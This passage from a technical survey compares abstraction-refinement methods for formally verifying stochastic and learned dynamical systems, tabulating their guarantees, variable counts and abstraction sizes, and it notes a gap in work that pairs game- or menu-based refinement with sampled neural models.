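|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | a path set that fails a statistical test | statistical for breaches, none for "safe" | 51 | 974 |
| Carr and colleagues | critical decisions | certain, for the extracted strategy | finite grid | none; 4,045,840 concrete states |
| Bacci and Parker, faulty actions | upper bound above the threshold | certain | 2 to 4 | 225,000 |
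| Bacci and Parker, random actions | spread of action probabilities | certain | 2 to 4 | 24,184 |
| Adams and colleagues | imprecise bounds | certain, for the learned model | up to 5 | about 15,000 |
| *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* | no refinement | statistical, for the real system | 2 | 16,384 |

The loop of Wang and colleagues handles ten times as many variables as any of the others and has the smallest abstraction. Its predicates use only the variables that help separate states, whereas a grid divides every variable. With two cells per variable, a grid over 51 variables would have 2^51 cells, or more than 10^15. However, the loop does not bound the behaviour of concrete states missing from the logs. The methods whose guarantees hold with certainty do bound every state in a cell, but none handles more than five variables.

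None of these systems combines game-based or menu-based refinement with a neural model whose transitions come from samples. Two literature searches for work since 2025 on refining abstractions of stochastic neural dynamics also found no such system, but they may have missed one because they did not use the names of the two methods or cover latent world models.
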